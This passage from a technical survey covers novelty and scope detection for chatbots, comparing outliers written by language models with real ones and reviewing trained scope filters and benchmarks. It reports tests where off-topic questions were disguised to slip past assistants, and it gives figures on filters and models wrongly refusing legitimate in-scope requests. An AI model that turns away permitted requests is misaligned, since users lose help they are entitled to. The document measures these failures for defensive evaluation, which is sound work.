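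Newer models have probably raised the share of outliers that are really new, at least when the label is clear and the known intents are narrow. No direct count confirms this, and the remaining errors are likely to be concentrated near the boundary, where a near-scope detector has to learn the most. For the bank, the developer could usefully give a second model all ten intents, with a short definition of each, and ask whether any of them covers "Someone used my card yesterday". If the answer is "report fraud", the developer can ask for a rewrite that doesn't involve fraud, or move the message into the training data for that intent.

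## How close do generated outliers come to real ones?

CoNAL's generated outliers improved its detector, but real examples of the held-out classes improved it much more. Abbas and colleagues focused on that comparison in their 2025 study, training a detector once on real outliers from the same source as the test novelties and once on text written by Llama 3 70B, an open language model. The generated text worked as well as the real outliers on maths problems but much worse on text close to the detector's scope, even though the prompts described the kind of novelty in the test.

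### The generated text and the two detectors

The method depends on how far the novelties lie from the scope. Llama generates near-scope examples from a single prompt. The bank's developer, for instance, could ask for banking requests that none of the ten intents covers. Far examples take two stages, and the second uses the output of the first. The developer could ask for a few sports questions, then paste them into a second prompt and ask for many more like them.

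Abbas and colleagues filtered the generated text before training on it. About half of the news stories checked in the CoNAL study were in scope, so a filter for the bank would have to remove messages that fit a known intent, as well as repeats and broken text.

They then built two versions of the detector, one with an extra class, which gives a toxicity classifier the third answer "novel", and one with a separate yes/no head. *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models* tried both designs on collections of linked texts. The yes/no head did so poorly that the paper omits its results. The extra class came within about one AUROC point of an energy-margin loss on three collections but fell ten points behind on the fourth. The choice of design can therefore matter more than modest differences between two sets of outliers.

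### Miss rates with generated and real outliers

The table shows the miss rate at 95% acceptance, so lower is better. The first three tests used a toxicity classifier. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and ToxiGen contains statements about minority groups.

| Novelties in the test | Generated outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 0% | 0% |
| SST-2 | 10.2% | 0.06% |
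| ToxiGen | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| First near-scope category of harmful text | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Second near-scope category of harmful text | 66.4% | 50.6% |

A maths problem, with its numbers, units and a question at the end, looks nothing like an angry comment. Almost any set of maths problems will teach the detector to tell the two apart, so it hardly matters whether people or a language model wrote them.

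The gap on film reviews is harder to explain. Out of 1,000 reviews, the detector trained on generated text would let about 100 through, while the one trained on real text would let through fewer than one. Part of that gap may come from the dataset's formatting. Sentences in SST-2 are mostly in lower case, with a space before each punctuation mark, and a detector trained on real SST-2 sentences can use those quirks to recognise the test sentences. Its 0.06% rate may therefore overstate how well it would do on film reviews from another website. Real outliers from the same source as the test are unusually useful for training, and few developers will have them.

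The ToxiGen outliers are labeled "real" text, but GPT-3 wrote them. That row therefore compares outliers from two language models, and those from the model that also produced the test set worked better.

The harm categories are the closest match to the bank's difficulty with "Please freeze my account". In the first category, real outliers cut the miss rate from 55.8% to 22.0%, so the detector could have learned much more than it did from Llama's text. In the second, the detector missed half of the novelties even when trained on real outliers. Better generated text is unlikely to fix that, at least with this detector and this amount of training data.

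The near-scope gap may arise because language models write about harmful subjects in a narrow way. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, had versions of Llama 3 and Qwen write toxic counterparts of neutral sentences, then used the pairs to train models that rewrite toxic text politely. These models scored up to 30% lower than models trained on human text. Pletenev and colleagues traced the lower scores to the language models' repeated use of a small set of insults. They didn't test novelty detectors, but a detector trained on such text could plausibly miss insults outside that set. A narrow vocabulary would matter less for maths problems.

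#### Comparison with scores that need no outliers

Abbas and colleagues also tested four scores that need no outliers, including one based on the largest probability. Training on generated text led to far fewer misses than these scores over their nine pairings of in-scope and novel data. So generated outliers can be much more useful than no outliers, even when they are much less useful than real ones.

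Generated outliers can also reduce accuracy on in-scope text. In one pairing, it fell from 83.5% to 68.9%, so about one in seven in-scope texts was no longer classified correctly. The extra "novel" class makes this possible, because every in-scope text that the classifier assigns to it counts as an error. If some of the generated outliers resemble in-scope text, the classifier will make more of these errors. A bank could easily prefer the old miss rate.

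### What the prompts gave away

The prompts in the paper's appendix leave Llama little to guess. They name the topic of the test dataset and copy the dataset's format. How much this reveals depends on the test:

- For maths problems, the topic and format are nearly a full description. One school maths problem is much like another.
- For SST-2, they reveal that the novelties will be short pieces of film reviews. Llama still has to guess how reviewers write and what they complain about.
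- For ToxiGen, they reveal the subject and the form of the statements, but toxicity can be open or veiled, and the wording varies a great deal.
- For the harm categories, the topic is a broad heading. Two people asked to write examples under it might produce quite different texts.

The miss rates with generated text rise in roughly the same order. That fits the idea that detection gets worse when the prompt specifies less, but the categories near the bottom of the list are also closer to the scope, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

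Naming the topic in the prompt changes what the test measures. Suppose the bank's developer prompts a model for "requests to freeze an account", trains on the results and then tests the detector on real requests to freeze an account. A low miss rate shows that the model can imitate a kind of message the developer already had in mind. It is little evidence that the detector would catch a request to add a joint account holder, if the developer never thought of that. CoNAL was stricter, because it deleted the true novel class whenever GPT-3 guessed it.

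Imitation is still useful because a developer often knows of a kind of novelty but has no examples of it. The bank may know that customers will ask about mortgages, which another department handles, and generating mortgage questions is a sensible way to prepare. But a developer would be wrong to expect the 0% rate on maths problems to hold for novelties that nobody named.

#### A family the detector had not seen

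In one experiment, Abbas and colleagues tested a detector on a kind of novelty missing from its training data. They trained it on synthetic toxic text and maths problems, with no examples of code, and it caught all the programming problems in the test.

This is better evidence of readiness than the main results, because the outlier family in the test was absent from training. But the test is still fairly easy. Programming problems are far from ordinary comments, and like maths problems, they set a task and expect an exact answer, so a detector that had learned to flag maths would probably flag code too. A harder test would leave out one near-scope harm category and train on others. For the bank, that would mean training on mortgage and insurance questions and testing on requests to freeze an account.

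### Three further tests of the method

Developers use reward models to score a chatbot's answers and train it towards better ones. The scores can be misleading for kinds of prompt the reward model wasn't trained to score, and a novelty detector can help by flagging those prompts. In this test, the result was 94.8 with generated outliers and 95.2 in the comparison run, a difference too small to worry about.

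Results were less favourable on selective classification, where a classifier may decline to answer and is scored on how often it is right when it does answer. On the harm categories, a classifier trained without outliers, using its largest class probability as its confidence, did better than the detector trained on generated text.

That result is awkward for the method. A plausible explanation is that wrong answers to in-scope texts count as errors here, along with any answers to novelties. Confidence is often low in both cases, so a confidence score can hold back "there's something odd about a payment" when the classifier gives fraud and transactions similar scores. Training a detector only to separate in-scope text from outliers doesn't teach it to hold that message back. If the bank cares about the total number of wrong answers, it should compare any new detector with its existing confidence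 score on the mix of messages it expects.

They also repeated the generation with an 8-billion-parameter model and report that the method greatly reduced misses across the model sizes they tried. Most developers can afford to generate large amounts of text with an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Generated papers in citation networks

Research on text-attributed graphs provides more comparisons of this kind. These graphs are collections of linked texts, like the citation networks in which Ma and colleagues held out whole topics. A classifier for a citation network judges each paper by its own text and by the papers it is linked to. A customer's message has no citations, so the numbers don't apply to a chatbot, but the question of how close generated outliers come to real ones is the same.

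GOE-LLM, the method in *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models*, has two versions. In the first, GPT-4o-mini writes titles and abstracts for ten invented papers on each held-out topic. The prompt contains the topic's name, so this version has the same weakness as the Llama prompts.

The second version uses existing papers as outliers instead of generating them. GPT-4o-mini is given 200 unlabelled papers from the collection and only the names of the known topics. Papers that it assigns to none of those topics become the outliers. In a balanced test, it classified only 72% to 84% of papers correctly, so some papers on known topics end up among the outliers.

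Both versions add outliers to GNNSafe, a detector that computes an energy for each text and spreads it along the links. GNNSafe++ is the same detector trained on real texts from the held-out topics. The table gives AUROC in percent. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed contain scientific papers, and Wiki-CS contains Wikipedia articles on computer science.

| Outliers | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Wiki-CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
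| None | 90.7 | 76.5 | 59.5 | 89.2 |
| Texts written by GPT-4o-mini | 92.2 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 90.0 |
| Real texts picked out by GPT-4o-mini | 92.6 | 81.1 | 89.9 | 90.1 |
| Real texts with correct labels | 93.7 | 81.8 | 88.5 | 90.5 |

Generated outliers improved detection by between a half and two-thirds as much as correctly labelled real ones did. The paper describes the two as comparable, which is fair for three of the collections, where the gap is about as large as the variation between training runs. But on Pubmed the gap is over nine points.

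Detectors with similar AUROCs can also differ in ways a user would notice. On Wiki-CS, ordinary outlier exposure with real texts had an AUROC of 91.7%, and the detector trained on generated texts had 90.0%. But at thresholds that caught 95% of novelties, the first wrongly flagged 42.5% of in-scope texts and the second 72.9%.

A few generated outliers were enough to improve detection considerably on Pubmed, which contains nearly 20,000 papers on diabetes in three classes, one of which was held out. Two generated papers raised AUROC from 59.5% to 66.9%, ten raised it to 79.1%, and twenty to 80.4%. The low starting point helps explain these large gains. It was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 14 points over five runs without outliers.

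The second version did better than the first on all four collections, and on Pubmed it slightly beat correctly labelled outliers. Its outliers are real papers, with real vocabulary and links, and GPT-4o-mini only had to sort them. Zheng, Chen and Huang had found that raw user logs worked very badly as outliers because so many of the messages were in scope. Sorting the logs with a language model first, even one that is wrong about a quarter of the time, may make them usable.

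#### Outliers written without the names of the test topics

Lv, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection via LLM-Guided Outlier Generation for Text-attributed Graph*, give the generator less help. Their method, LLMGuard, gives GPT-4o only the known topics and prompts it for three related topics for each one. For "machine learning", it might return "data mining". LLMGuard then gives GPT-4o a real in-scope paper and some of its neighbours, and prompts it to write a new paper on one of the suggested topics. Two small networks determine which existing papers to link to the new one.

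Lv and colleagues started from GNNSafe++ and replaced its collected outliers with generated ones. The table gives miss rates at 95% acceptance:

| Detector | Cora | Large set of research papers | Amazon products | Wiki-CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNSafe, no outliers | 31.2% | 86.9% | 72.3% | 64.4% |
| GNNSafe++, collected outliers | 33.0% | 78.3% | 80.9% | 61.6% |
| LLMGuard, generated outliers | 23.1% | 74.2% | 31.6% | 51.1% |

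In Lv and colleagues' tests, generated outliers beat real ones every time, the opposite of what Abbas and colleagues found. But the two studies mean different things by "real". In Abbas and colleagues' toxicity and harm tests, the real outliers came from the same source as the test novelties. Lv and colleagues used collected outliers, which they describe as often too easy to tell from in-scope text. On two of the four datasets, these outliers made the detector worse than using none. Well-targeted generated outliers can easily beat real ones like these.

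Some of the gain may also be unrelated to how close the generated papers are to the detector's scope. When Lv and colleagues replaced their near-scope papers with ones the language model generated at random, AUROC on Cora fell only from 96.1% to 94.3%, still above the 92.7% for collected outliers. On the large set of research papers it fell from 76.6% to 74.8%, against 74.4% for collected ones. Close topics therefore added a little under two points in each case. Using random papers also lowered the miss rate on Cora, from 29.4% to 23.1%, but leaving out the full method's fine-tuning of a local model lowered it more, to 17.3%. Since variants differ this much, a gap of a few points is weak evidence.

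LLMGuard's generator could also have guessed some of the held-out topics, which in Cora are well-known research fields. Lv and colleagues describe no step for deleting such guesses, as CoNAL does. A test without that step is easier for well-known research topics than it would be for a bank's own products, because the generator is more likely to guess the topics.

#### A less favourable rerun in 2026

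Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Both Topology and Text Matter*, reran LLMGuard and GOE-LLM on six collections. They didn't test the detectors from the toxicity study, and they describe only the version of GOE-LLM that sorts real papers. LLMGuard is therefore the only method in their comparison that trains on text written by a language model. The table gives miss rates at 95% acceptance. GRASP is another detector that uses no outliers; it adds links to the graph so that novelty scores spread more usefully between neighbours.

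| Detector | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Wiki-CS | History books | Large set of research papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNSafe, no outliers | 50.5% | 69.8% | 67.3% | 53.5% | 47.7% | 60.8% |
| LLMGuard, generated outliers | 42.4% | 63.8% | 58.4% | 46.4% | 41.3% | 52.5% |
| GRASP, no outliers | 32.8% | 64.6% | 35.9% | 20.3% | 43.0% | 27.4% |

GRASP had a higher AUROC than the methods based on language models on all six collections. Zhu and colleagues write that it consistently outperformed them, but LLMGuard had slightly lower miss rates on Citeseer and the history books. GRASP's miss rates were much lower on the other four. Making better use of the links helped more than generating outliers, much as a better encoder seemed to help more than extra mixtures in DROID.

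LLMGuard's miss rate for novelties was still six to nine percentage points lower than GNNSafe's on every collection. But its AUROC was higher only on Citeseer, and it was much lower on the large set of research papers (82.4% against 88.0%). So the generated outliers helped at this one threshold but did not improve the ranking of texts overall.

GOE-LLM's large gain on Pubmed disappeared when Zhu and colleagues reran the comparison. In the original paper, sorting real papers raised AUROC from 59.5% to 89.9%. In the rerun, GNNSafe reached 88.4% with no outliers and GOE-LLM reached 86.1%, so the original starting point was unusually low. The rerun isn't a strict replication, because the choice of held-out topics can differ. On Cora, for example, Zhu and colleagues held out four topics, while the two earlier papers held out three. They were also promoting their own method and may have tuned the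 others less carefully. Still, a 30-point gain that depends so heavily on the set-up deserves little weight.

They argue that language models provide two kinds of outliers, both imperfect. Text written from the names of known topics seldom overlaps with the scope but doesn't look much like the real novelties. Real unlabelled papers look more like them, but the language model mislabels some. The evidence for the first point is mostly plots of scores and common words on Cora. That point also fits the near-scope results for harmful text, where Llama's examples had the right subject but still helped the detector less than real ones did.

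Their own method, LG-Plug, is meant to find realistic outliers with fewer wrong labels. It groups similar unlabelled papers into clusters and has a language model name the topics of a few papers near the centre of each. It uses papers from a cluster as outliers only if none of the cluster's most common topics is a known one. One bad judgement therefore can't turn a doubtful paper into an outlier.

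Adding LG-Plug to GNNSafe reduced the miss rate from 50.5% to 23.6% on Cora and from 67.3% to 27.6% on Pubmed. Without the step that keeps only papers near the centre of a cluster, the rates were 39.5% and 42.1%. LG-Plug also trains a new representation of the texts, so the improvement isn't due to the outliers alone. LG-Plug took 70 seconds on Cora, compared with an hour and a half for LLMGuard.

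The bank could do something similar with a month of unlabelled messages. If one cluster was mostly about freezing accounts, the developer would have real near-scope outliers for a topic that nobody had to think of in advance. But that requires a chatbot that customers are already using.

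## Can a scope filter for a chatbot be trained before it has any users?

Before launch, the bank has no customer messages to cluster, but it has a description of what the chatbot is for. If the chatbot runs on a large language model, that description is usually in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model ahead of the user's messages. The developer can have a language model invent requests that fit the description and requests that don't, then use both sets to train a scope filter, a small detector that checks each request before the chatbot answers it.

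Singapore's Government Technology Agency has used such a filter since September 2024. These filters make almost no errors in tests on generated text, but they catch fewer of the off-topic requests that people write. There is little evidence yet about requests that fall just outside the chatbot's scope.

### Reading the scope along with the request

A chatbot of this kind needs a filter because the model behind it can answer almost anything. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024) cites the example of shopping bots that give coding advice.

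Most of the detectors described so far learn a single scope in training, so every new chatbot needs a new detector. Rodrigues and Vas tested an extreme case by splitting CLINC150's 150 intents between two imaginary apps. RoBERTa, trained on the first app's 75 intents, was right on 96.8% of that app's requests and on none of the second app's, because it had no outputs for the second app's intents. Claude Haiku, prompted with the relevant app's list of intents, was right on 94.3% of the first app's requests and 93.9% of the second's.

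A small filter can be equally flexible if it takes two inputs, the system prompt and the user's request, and returns the probability that they don't match. Its training pairs come from many invented chatbots, so it has to learn to compare the request with the system prompt.

If the bank's system prompt begins "Help customers manage their accounts", the message "Please freeze my account" is in scope. If the prompt instead allows only the ten supported intents, and freezing an account isn't one of them, the same message is out of scope. A filter trained only to recognize banking messages will get one of these cases wrong.

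### Two million generated pairs

Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, describe how the Singapore agency builds these filters. The developers first write down what counts as misuse, including edge cases. They define a request as off-topic if it isn't relevant to the system prompt, which they say works best when the prompt describes a specific, closed-ended task. In one of their examples, a travel assistant should treat a question about affordable hotels in Paris as on-topic and a request to debug Python code as off-topic.

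They then had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and requests. In each generation, the model wrote a system prompt along with requests that matched it and requests that didn't. To keep the pairs varied, they changed the length of the prompts, supplied random seed words and rotated real examples of system prompts.

They trained two small classifiers on the pairs:

- The cross-encoder, built on RoBERTa, reads the system prompt and the request as one continuous text.
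- The bi-encoder, with 33 million parameters, turns the two texts into separate representations. Extra layers then compare them before the classifier makes its decision.

On 17,201 generated pairs kept out of training, the cross-encoder's F1 was 99% and the bi-encoder's was 97%. Measuring the similarity between the two texts in each pair, with no training on the pairs, gave an F1 of 59% and caught only 42% of off-topic requests.

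Text from the same generator is an easy test, so Chua and colleagues also tested the filters on pairs written by other language models. Both filters scored 99% on a small set from Gemini and Claude. The table gives results, in percent, for a larger set from Llama 3.1 405B and for JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests.

| Test set | Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
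|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o pairs | Cross-encoder | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4o pairs | Bi-encoder | 99 | 95 | 97 |
| Llama pairs | Cross-encoder | 97 | 94 | 96 |
| Llama pairs | Bi-encoder | 97 | 90 | 93 |
| JailbreakBench | Cross-encoder | 76 | 68 | 72 |
| JailbreakBench | Bi-encoder | 84 | 82 | 83 |

(The paper lists an F1 of 99% for the bi-encoder on the Llama pairs, but its precision and recall give 93%.)

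Changing the generator lowered each filter's recall by about five points. This modest drop suggests that the filters learned more than patterns specific to GPT-4o's writing. But all of these generators probably write similar kinds of off-topic request. If they all tend to pair a travel assistant with a coding question, similar recall across generators shows little about how the filters would handle a customer who asks the travel assistant for help with a visa.

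A filter trained to judge relevance could also accept messages that a bank's intent classifier gets wrong. For example, a request to freeze an account is clearly relevant to a banking assistant, even if the assistant has no routine for it.

### What the outside tests measure

The JailbreakBench figures are much lower, but most of them don't measure scope. Chua and colleagues paired the benchmark's requests with system prompts drawn at random from their generated data, reasoning that a harmful request is off-topic for any sensible business application. That seems fair, so recall is meaningful here. The cross-encoder caught 68% of these off-topic requests and the bi-encoder caught 82%.

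The test can penalize a scope filter for correctly flagging harmless requests, because its labels separate harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, a request for a short story might be paired with a random system prompt that describes a tool for reading invoices. The request is off-topic, so a good scope filter should flag it, but the test counts that flag as a false alarm.

A perfect scope filter would therefore flag nearly everything. If the test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the filter's precision would be about 50% and its F1 about 67%, worse than either trained filter.

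With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the bi-encoder's published precision of 84% and recall of 82% imply that it flagged about 16 of every 100 harmless requests. The cross-encoder flagged about 21. The harmless requests were paired with prompts at random, so most were probably off-topic. If so, the filters missed about four in five of them.

Chua and colleagues could report only recall on three other collections because these contain only harmful requests. A filter that blocked every request would have 100% recall on them.

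The filters may still work well in the agency's own chatbots, but the outside tests provide no usable estimate of how often a filter would block a legitimate request. To estimate this rate, a developer needs real requests paired with the system prompts of the chatbots that received them.

### Off-topic requests written by people

*CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) provides a better test of generated training data. The researchers trained chatbots to decline off-topic requests themselves, without a separate filter. As before, the system prompt set the scope and the training data was generated. A language model wrote 1,080 conversations across nine domains, such as health and travel, and then five off-topic requests for each. The researchers kept all the banking conversations for testing.

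They also asked two experts to write off-topic requests for 20 of the banking conversations. The table gives the share of off-topic requests that each model declined:

| Model | Written by GPT-4 | Written by experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no extra training | 74.0% | 52.5% |
| 43-billion-parameter model, no extra training | 22.9% | 10.1% |
| Same model, trained on GPT-4's requests | 99.2% | 74.7% |
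| Same model, trained on Mixtral's requests | 99.8% | 94.9% |

Training helped a great deal on both tests, and also in a domain the model hadn't trained on. But the near-perfect result on generated requests was misleading, because the model missed about one in four requests written by experts.

The model trained on requests from Mixtral, a smaller open model, refused more of the experts' requests, but a larger share of its refusals were mistakes. Its precision was 80.3%, compared with 96.1% for the model trained on GPT-4's requests. Mixtral had often written on-topic requests by mistake. The researchers filtered out many of these, but any that remained would have taught the model to refuse on-topic requests.

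Sreedhar and colleagues then looked at why the experts' requests were harder. About two-thirds of the generated requests, but only a third of the experts', broke the rule about which subjects were allowed, as when someone asks a banking assistant about the history of the Federal Reserve. The experts' requests more often broke rules about tone, forbidden subjects or the order of the conversation.

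The experts also stayed closer to the previous message. After a chatbot books a flight to Miami, "Can you recommend a good book to read?" changes the subject abruptly, while "What are some of the best beaches near Miami?" follows naturally but is still outside the chatbot's job. A developer who asks for "off-topic requests" will mostly get abrupt changes of subject, so it is better to ask explicitly for out-of-scope requests that follow from the conversation.

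The expert test is small and covers one domain. The experts were also trying to be difficult, so ordinary customers may be easier to handle. Still, the gap is consistent with the results on harmful text, where a detector learned much less from Llama's near-scope examples than from real ones.

### Matching generated requests to real ones

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, try to make generated requests look more like those of real users. They work at the bank JPMorgan Chase, and one of their tests used a chatbot that answers questions about a cash management product. Their method uses three prompted language models:

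1. A generator writes off-topic queries from a description of the scope and some real, in-scope queries.
2. A discriminator sees one real query and one generated query, decides which is generated and explains why.
3. An optimiser rewrites the generator's prompt to remove whatever gave the generated queries away.

The cycle repeats until the optimiser finds little to improve or reaches a set number of rounds. This resembles a generative adversarial network, except that written explanations replace numerical gradients. The discriminator's prompt stays fixed. When the researchers let it change too, the discriminator drifted into detecting harmful content, which was an easy shortcut because every generated query broke a rule and every real one was harmless.

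The classifier's in-scope examples are all real and its off-topic examples are all generated, so it could take a similar shortcut and learn to recognise generated text rather than off-topic requests. The discriminator is meant to remove the clues that make this possible. Chua and colleagues avoided the problem by generating both kinds of request, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) avoids it by giving both kinds the style of real requests.

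Lakara and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on 250 real queries and 250 generated ones. They tested it on 200 real queries, 46 of which people had labelled off-topic. For comparison, the table includes a filter that accepts every query. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for off-topic and in-scope queries. The last column is estimated from the other two.

| Filter | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Off-topic queries caught, of 46 |
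|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 77% | 44% | 0 |
| Gemma, untrained | 77% | 44% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 72% | 45% | about 2 |
| Trained on data from a single pass | 73% | 45% | about 2 |
| Gemma, trained with Fence | 76% | 66% | about 22 |

Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because accepting every query scores higher than the best filter. Macro F1 does show an improvement. Repeatedly revising the generator's prompt raised the number of off-topic queries caught from about two to about 22. But the Fence filter still missed about half of the off-topic queries, and it also flagged roughly 24 of the 154 in-scope ones, a rate that would turn away many customers of a busy chatbot.

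The same figures suggest that these queries were hard. GPT-5.2 is a capable model and probably wouldn't accept questions about sport or cookery when told to check for off-topic queries. Many of the 46 were probably close to the product, or the prompt described the boundary poorly. Another language model had written that prompt, so a more carefully written prompt might have narrowed the gap.

Fence also relied on existing users, because its 250 real queries came from a chatbot already in production. It suits a pilot that has received a few hundred messages, hardly any of them off-topic.

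### Asking a language model directly

A language model that can write the training data can presumably also classify the requests. Chua and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o mini a system prompt and a request and asking only whether the two were related. With no training for the task, it reached an F1 of 97%, equal to the bi-encoder and two points below the cross-encoder.

The gap between GPT-4o mini and the trained filters matters more when few messages are off-topic. GPT-4o mini's precision was 95%, against 99% for the trained filters. If the test was evenly split, GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged about 5% of on-topic requests and the cross-encoder about 1%. If 20 of the bank's next 1,000 messages were off-topic, both would catch nearly all 20, but GPT-4o mini would also block about 51 legitimate messages and the cross-encoder about ten. This comparison favours the trained filters, however,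 because the same generator produced the off-topic examples they were trained and tested on.

Real messages are harder for a language model to judge. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) gave seven models the intents of several deployed assistants, with descriptions and examples. The model that rejected messages best caught an average of 64.1% of out-of-scope messages across six datasets, but 26.8% on questions from a shopping forum. A small encoder averaged only 48.9%, even after training on outliers made by deleting or scrambling keywords.

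They also ran a controlled experiment with 20 narrow intents about laptops, such as finding one within a budget. They merged up to five of these at a time into broader ones, and varied how many intents the model had to choose from. Out-of-scope detection got worse as the intents became broader and more numerous, and it declined faster for the language models than for the small encoder. So a bank that relies on a language model to judge scope should describe ten specific intents rather than a few broad ones such as "account help".

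The number of intents may matter less for newer models, since the Claude Haiku model that Rodrigues and Vas tested did well with all 150 CLINC150 intents in its prompt. But the two studies aren't directly comparable, because CLINC150's intents are mostly narrow and crowd workers wrote its requests.

#### Letting the chatbot refuse for itself

The simplest option is to instruct the chatbot itself to decline off-topic requests, without a separate judge. This worked less well in the Singapore tests, where GPT-4o mini's F1 was 91% when it had to answer requests and ignore irrelevant ones, compared with 97% when it only had to judge them.

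Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested this option on a larger scale. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants and sent them exam questions on unrelated subjects. They also had a language model disguise each question as something within the assistant's job. The table gives results for five models, in percent:

| Model | In-scope requests accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
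|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 |

The leading models of 2025 hardly needed a filter for plain off-topic questions, and newer ones may well do better on disguised ones. Cheaper models, which a high-volume chatbot is likely to use, were much less reliable. All the questions were far from the assistants' work in substance, so the results are weak evidence of how models handle requests just outside an assistant's scope.

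As a human resources assistant, Llama 3.3 70B normally refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53.0% immediately after it had answered a disguised one. A filter that checks each message separately avoids this problem, but it lacks the context needed to classify a reply such as "yes, the second one". Chua and colleagues plan to extend their filter to whole conversations.

Better prompting may remove some of the need for training. Lei and colleagues reminded the model in each user message to go back to the system prompt. With this reminder, Llama refused 85.4% of disguised questions and still accepted 98.3% of in-scope requests. But the same reminder lowered Gemma 3 27B's acceptance rate for in-scope requests from 73.7% to 37.1%, so a developer should test it on such requests before using it.

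#### Speed and cost

Speed is the main remaining argument for a trained filter. In the study by Arora and colleagues, the small encoder took 0.03 seconds per message and Claude 3 Haiku took 1.7 seconds. Models that reason before answering can take far longer. The maker of *ScopeGuard*, a family of trained scope classifiers, reports that GPT-5.2 took an average of 51 seconds on the company's own test and was less accurate than the ScopeGuard classifiers.

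One option in between is a model that reads any written policy and checks text against it. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained such models in *DynaGuard* and report results competitive with those of leading reasoning models in a fraction of the time.

Another option is to use the large model only for doubtful messages. Arora and colleagues ran their encoder up to 20 times on each message with small random changes to the network, and sent the message to a language model when the answers disagreed. On messages like those in the training data, this method scored within about two F1 points of the language model alone, with roughly half the average delay. Zaera and colleagues' two-stage system works in much the same way.

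The best choice for the bank probably depends on how many messages its chatbot receives. If a new chatbot gets a few hundred messages a day, the developer can afford to have a cheap language model such as Claude Haiku judge each one. The developer can then check a sample of those judgements and use the corrected messages to train a faster filter as traffic grows. A bank that needs the faster filter on the first day can start with generated pairs. Chua and colleagues recommend sampling and labelling real requests as soon as the chatbot is live, then retraining on them.

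## How does the choice of outliers decide what is caught and what is missed?

Training on outliers teaches a detector to separate in-scope text from those particular outliers. In the ideal case, its score for a kind of text depends only on how common that kind is among the in-scope messages compared with the outliers. Detectors trained on different sets of outliers can therefore make opposite decisions about "Please freeze my account". In experiments on images, training on a narrow set of outliers sometimes made a detector worse at catching some novelties than training on none. Using more varied outliers reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

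### What a detector learns in the ideal case

Suppose the bank trains a yes/no detector on 1,000 in-scope messages and 1,000 outliers, and the detector can't tell 100 of these texts apart, 80 of them in scope and 20 of them outliers. It has to give all 100 the same score. The score that minimises its training loss is 80/100, a probability of 0.80 that the text is in scope.

The same reasoning works for any kind of text. Let p be the share of in-scope text that is of this kind, and q the share of outliers. (For continuous inputs such as images, p and q are densities.) If the detector gives this kind of text a probability g of being in scope, the text adds an amount to the loss that is proportional to

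−p log g − q log(1 − g)

The slope with respect to g is −p/g + q/(1 − g), which is zero when

g = p/(p + q)

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive the general result and use it to compare several ways of training on outliers. If later novelties come from the same source as the outliers, no score can separate them from in-scope text better than g. If they come from somewhere else, g may separate them poorly, because it only measures whether a text is more typical of the in-scope messages or of the outliers.

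Adding more outliers of the same kinds does not change the ideal detector's decisions, as long as the developer resets the threshold to accept the same share of in-scope messages. With four outliers for every in-scope message, the formula becomes p/(p + 4q), which lowers the probabilities. The order of the texts stays the same because both versions of the formula depend only on the ratio of p to q.

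#### Two outlier sets for the same bank

Suppose that all the text the bank's chatbot could receive falls into four regions:

- The core contains ordinary messages about the ten intents.
- The near-scope region contains banking requests that resemble an intent without clearly matching it. Most are novelties, but some in-scope messages land here too, such as "Someone used my card yesterday".
- The far region contains text from other domains.
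- The last region contains text that nobody set out to generate, such as a pasted error log. Only stray examples get into the training data.

The developer can choose between a far corpus, such as encyclopedia sentences, and a near-scope set written by a language model. The near-scope set mistakenly includes a few messages that are in scope.

| Region | In-scope text, p | Far corpus, q | p/(p + q) | Near-scope set, q | p/(p + q) |
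|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Near-scope | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Far | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Never generated on purpose | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

A detector that flags anything with a probability below 0.5 will accept near-scope messages such as "Please freeze my account" if it was trained with the far corpus, but flag them if it was trained with the near-scope set. The in-scope messages are the same in both cases.

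The second detector raises more false alarms as a result. It flags 9% of in-scope messages, compared with 1% for the first, because 8% of them lie in the near-scope region. If the bank required it to accept 95% of in-scope messages, it would have to accept part of that region. Because its probability is lowest there, it would also accept everything in the far region. Real scores vary within a region, so the outcome would rarely be this extreme, but better outliers can't separate in-scope messages from novelties where the two overlap.

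A mixture of the two sets can work even when few of its outliers are near-scope. If a tenth of the outliers come from the near-scope set and the rest from the far corpus, q for the near-scope region is 0.108. The probability there drops from 0.80 to 0.43, which is low enough to flag, and the probability in the far region stays at 0.01.

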